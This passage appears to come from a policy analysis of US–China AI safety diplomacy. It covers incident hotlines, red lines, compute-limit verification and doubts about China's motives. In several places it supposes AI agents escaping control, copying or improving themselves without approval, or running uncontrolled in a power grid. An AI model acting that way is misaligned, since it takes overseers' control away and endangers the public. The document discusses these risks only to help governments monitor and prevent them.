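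Xiao's September proposal is the broadest. She would start with misuse of AI by criminals and terrorists, and wants the two governments to identify kinds of critical infrastructure that deserve protection and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. A joint working group would deal with malfunctions, testing and reporting. She thinks the effects of AI on children, jobs and education may be the least sensitive subjects, and so an easy way to show goodwill. For emergencies, she would start with named contact points in the relevant agencies and build a more formal mechanism later. She also criticises Beijing for not having published a clear agenda of its own by September.

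The three agree on exchanging test methods and differ mainly over limits on government conduct and over the rest of the US-China relationship. A list of forbidden cyber activities would restrict what governments do, so it goes further than the information exchange MacCarthy and Schonander have in mind. Xiao also asks both sides not to impose new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a round of talks. The US government would see that as an indirect concession on chips, and in November it issued its rule on remote access three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

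Singer's subject is the best place to start the technical talks, because it covers the gravest dangers and commits neither side to restraint. The contact points Xiao proposes should come even earlier, since each government could name an official immediately without revealing anything about a model. Her suggestion about children and jobs is harmless but would take up the time of the few officials who understand frontier AI.

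### What unofficial talks have produced

Track-two participants have mostly produced ideas and a shared vocabulary for discussing them. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety and proposed red lines for AI systems, including copying or improving themselves without human approval and carrying out serious cyberattacks on their own. In Venice that September, they discussed how countries might check each other's claims. Bucknall and colleagues cite that meeting as a reason for studying verification.

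The experts who warned in September 2026 about having only minutes to decide came from a US–China dialogue that helps to inform official discussions. They proposed putting nuclear systems off limits to AI interference, keeping consequential cyberattacks under human control, and opening a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*. The White House announced a channel for AI incidents eight days after AsiaOne published the warning. Bessent had probably prepared his proposal before the story appeared, so the timing doesn't show that the experts prompted it. But officials with very little time could use work others had already done.

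Other meetings have produced practical tools. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing*, members of an American delegation describe presenting a method for spotting early signs of loss of control, based on how intelligence agencies look for warnings of a crisis. They presented it at forums in Shanghai and Beijing, where they also held private discussions. Agreed warning signs would help with the incident channel, because officials could discuss an agent's behaviour before it caused damage.

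These talks can't settle much by themselves. The people who understand frontier models mostly work in companies and universities, while governments have the authority to act, a split Xiao calls an "expertise-authority gap". Kyle Chan of Brookings said at the October discussion that an official dialogue matters because it shows approval from the top in China. He suggested starting with "selective sharing" of limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public.

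### Which promises can anyone check?

Verification matters most when a country would lose something by keeping a promise alone. Washington gains from a safer sandbox even if Beijing never builds one, so it does not need to inspect Chinese sandboxes before improving its own. Verification matters more for a promise not to train a powerful model, because a rival that secretly broke it could get ahead.

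| Promise | What outsiders can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Publish safety results with each major release | Whether the results appear; for open models, whether others can repeat them | Tests the company ran and left out |
| Keep the weights of the most dangerous models private | Whether the weights appear online | Theft and private copies |
| Keep people in control of nuclear launches | Very little | Software and procedures inside the command system |
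| Limit the computing power used to train a model | The size and power supply of large data centres | What the chips are computing; small or disguised sites |

The limit on computing power is the easiest to put in numbers. California's law on frontier developers covers those that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A modern AI chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a developer might use 40 per cent of that in practice. At that rate, 10,000 chips would need about 290 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, and 100,000 chips would need about 29. Inspectors who visited the larger site every three months could miss an entire training run.

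In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally store a fingerprint of the model they are training. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and ask the developer to account for the fingerprints they found. If a country secretly used 10,000 of its million chips to train a forbidden model, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. But the method works only for chips the inspectors know about, and smugglers already move advanced chips across borders.

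In 2025, Bucknall and colleagues described hardware checks as still at an early stage and thought the checks would have to withstand physical tampering. Some audit methods might show that a company had reported its results accurately or trained a model on the data it named. Mathematical proofs can show that some software meets a specification, but Bucknall and colleagues found this approach badly underdeveloped for language models and complex agents. An inspector might therefore be able to confirm how much computing a company had used but not whether the resulting model was safe.

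Inspectors may also see more than the inspected country is willing to reveal. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries flew over one another's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so observers got only the detail everyone had agreed to. For AI, a sealed device could report only a data centre's total computing use. American and Chinese engineers would have to design it together, or each side would suspect a back door.

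Joint work on verification has a precedent. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but for years they disagreed over how to measure an explosion. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each side's scientists measured a blast at the other's test site. The treaty came into force in 1990. Research on verification can therefore begin, and probably has to begin, long before governments are ready for a limit.

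The prospects for an actual limit are poor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues that the superpowers' treaty-based approach is unlikely to work among three nuclear "peers". New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February without a successor. The paper adds that AI in nuclear systems may offer more room for agreement than other AI or nuclear issues, probably through measures less formal than a treaty.

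American politics would also be an obstacle. At the Shenzhen meeting Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had written in September that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", Stan reported. An administration with these views would find it hard to accept foreign inspectors in American data centres, even under a treaty between two countries, which is not global governance.

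### The case for doubting China's motives

Sceptics have a good precedent in the cyber agreement of September 2015. On their view, Beijing gained time and gave up little. The Obama administration was preparing sanctions over Chinese theft of commercial secrets when Xi sent a senior envoy to Washington. The two presidents then promised that neither government would support such theft, and set up a hotline, and Washington did not impose the sanctions. The security firm FireEye saw fewer Chinese intrusions, but the decline had begun a year before the agreement. By 2018 a senior American official was saying that China had broken its promise.

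In talks about AI, Chinese officials might likewise learn how American companies test their models, ask for a pause in chip controls to keep the talks cordial, and offer promises that nobody can check. Elmgren and Koh acknowledge that China has previously sought concessions in return for joining bilateral mechanisms. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, told the Brookings discussion that arms control was not a suitable framework for AI at this stage, because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data. He preferred to discuss standards, principles and guidelines. According to a column republished by Jewish World Review, only five of ten leading Chinese developers reported safety results with any release over the past year.

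So far, the talks do not appear to have delayed American controls. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent kept chips out of his alert proposal in September. Washington also tightened the chip rules in the week of the Shenzhen summit. The risk of delay could return if an American president wanted a diplomatic success badly enough, as sceptics think happened in 2015.

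The fear of losing technology applies to some kinds of cooperation much more than others. A Chinese official who learns that an American AI agent has escaped, and which servers it is using, gains almost nothing that would help to build a better agent. Sharing detailed methods for getting the most out of a model in a cyberattack would be riskier, and Singer and Bucknall et al. both advise caution about doing so.

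Elmgren and Koh respond that neither side can extract concessions for a channel that both want. They point out that China's 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and that Mythos worried Chinese experts too. Their argument is persuasive for sharing warnings, but would be less so for a cap on training, which would burden the two countries unequally.

Beijing also has reason to be suspicious. If a Chinese company's AI agent escaped and the government reported it, American politicians might cite the report as a reason to ban the company's products. Each government would therefore have to promise not to use the other's warnings as evidence for sanctions, and the other might not believe that promise. Starting with accidents that are already public, as Chan suggests, would reduce the problem because neither side would be disclosing anything new.

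The objection that promises cannot be checked is enough to rule out some agreements, such as a secret limit on training. It is much weaker against a channel for reporting AI incidents, because a government that receives no warnings is no worse off than it is today, as long as it does not relax its own defences. The two governments could also easily test the channel by sending messages at unannounced times. If nobody in Beijing or Washington replied within the hour, officials would learn that the channel was not working before they needed it to report an emergency, such as an uncontrolled AI agent in a power grid.
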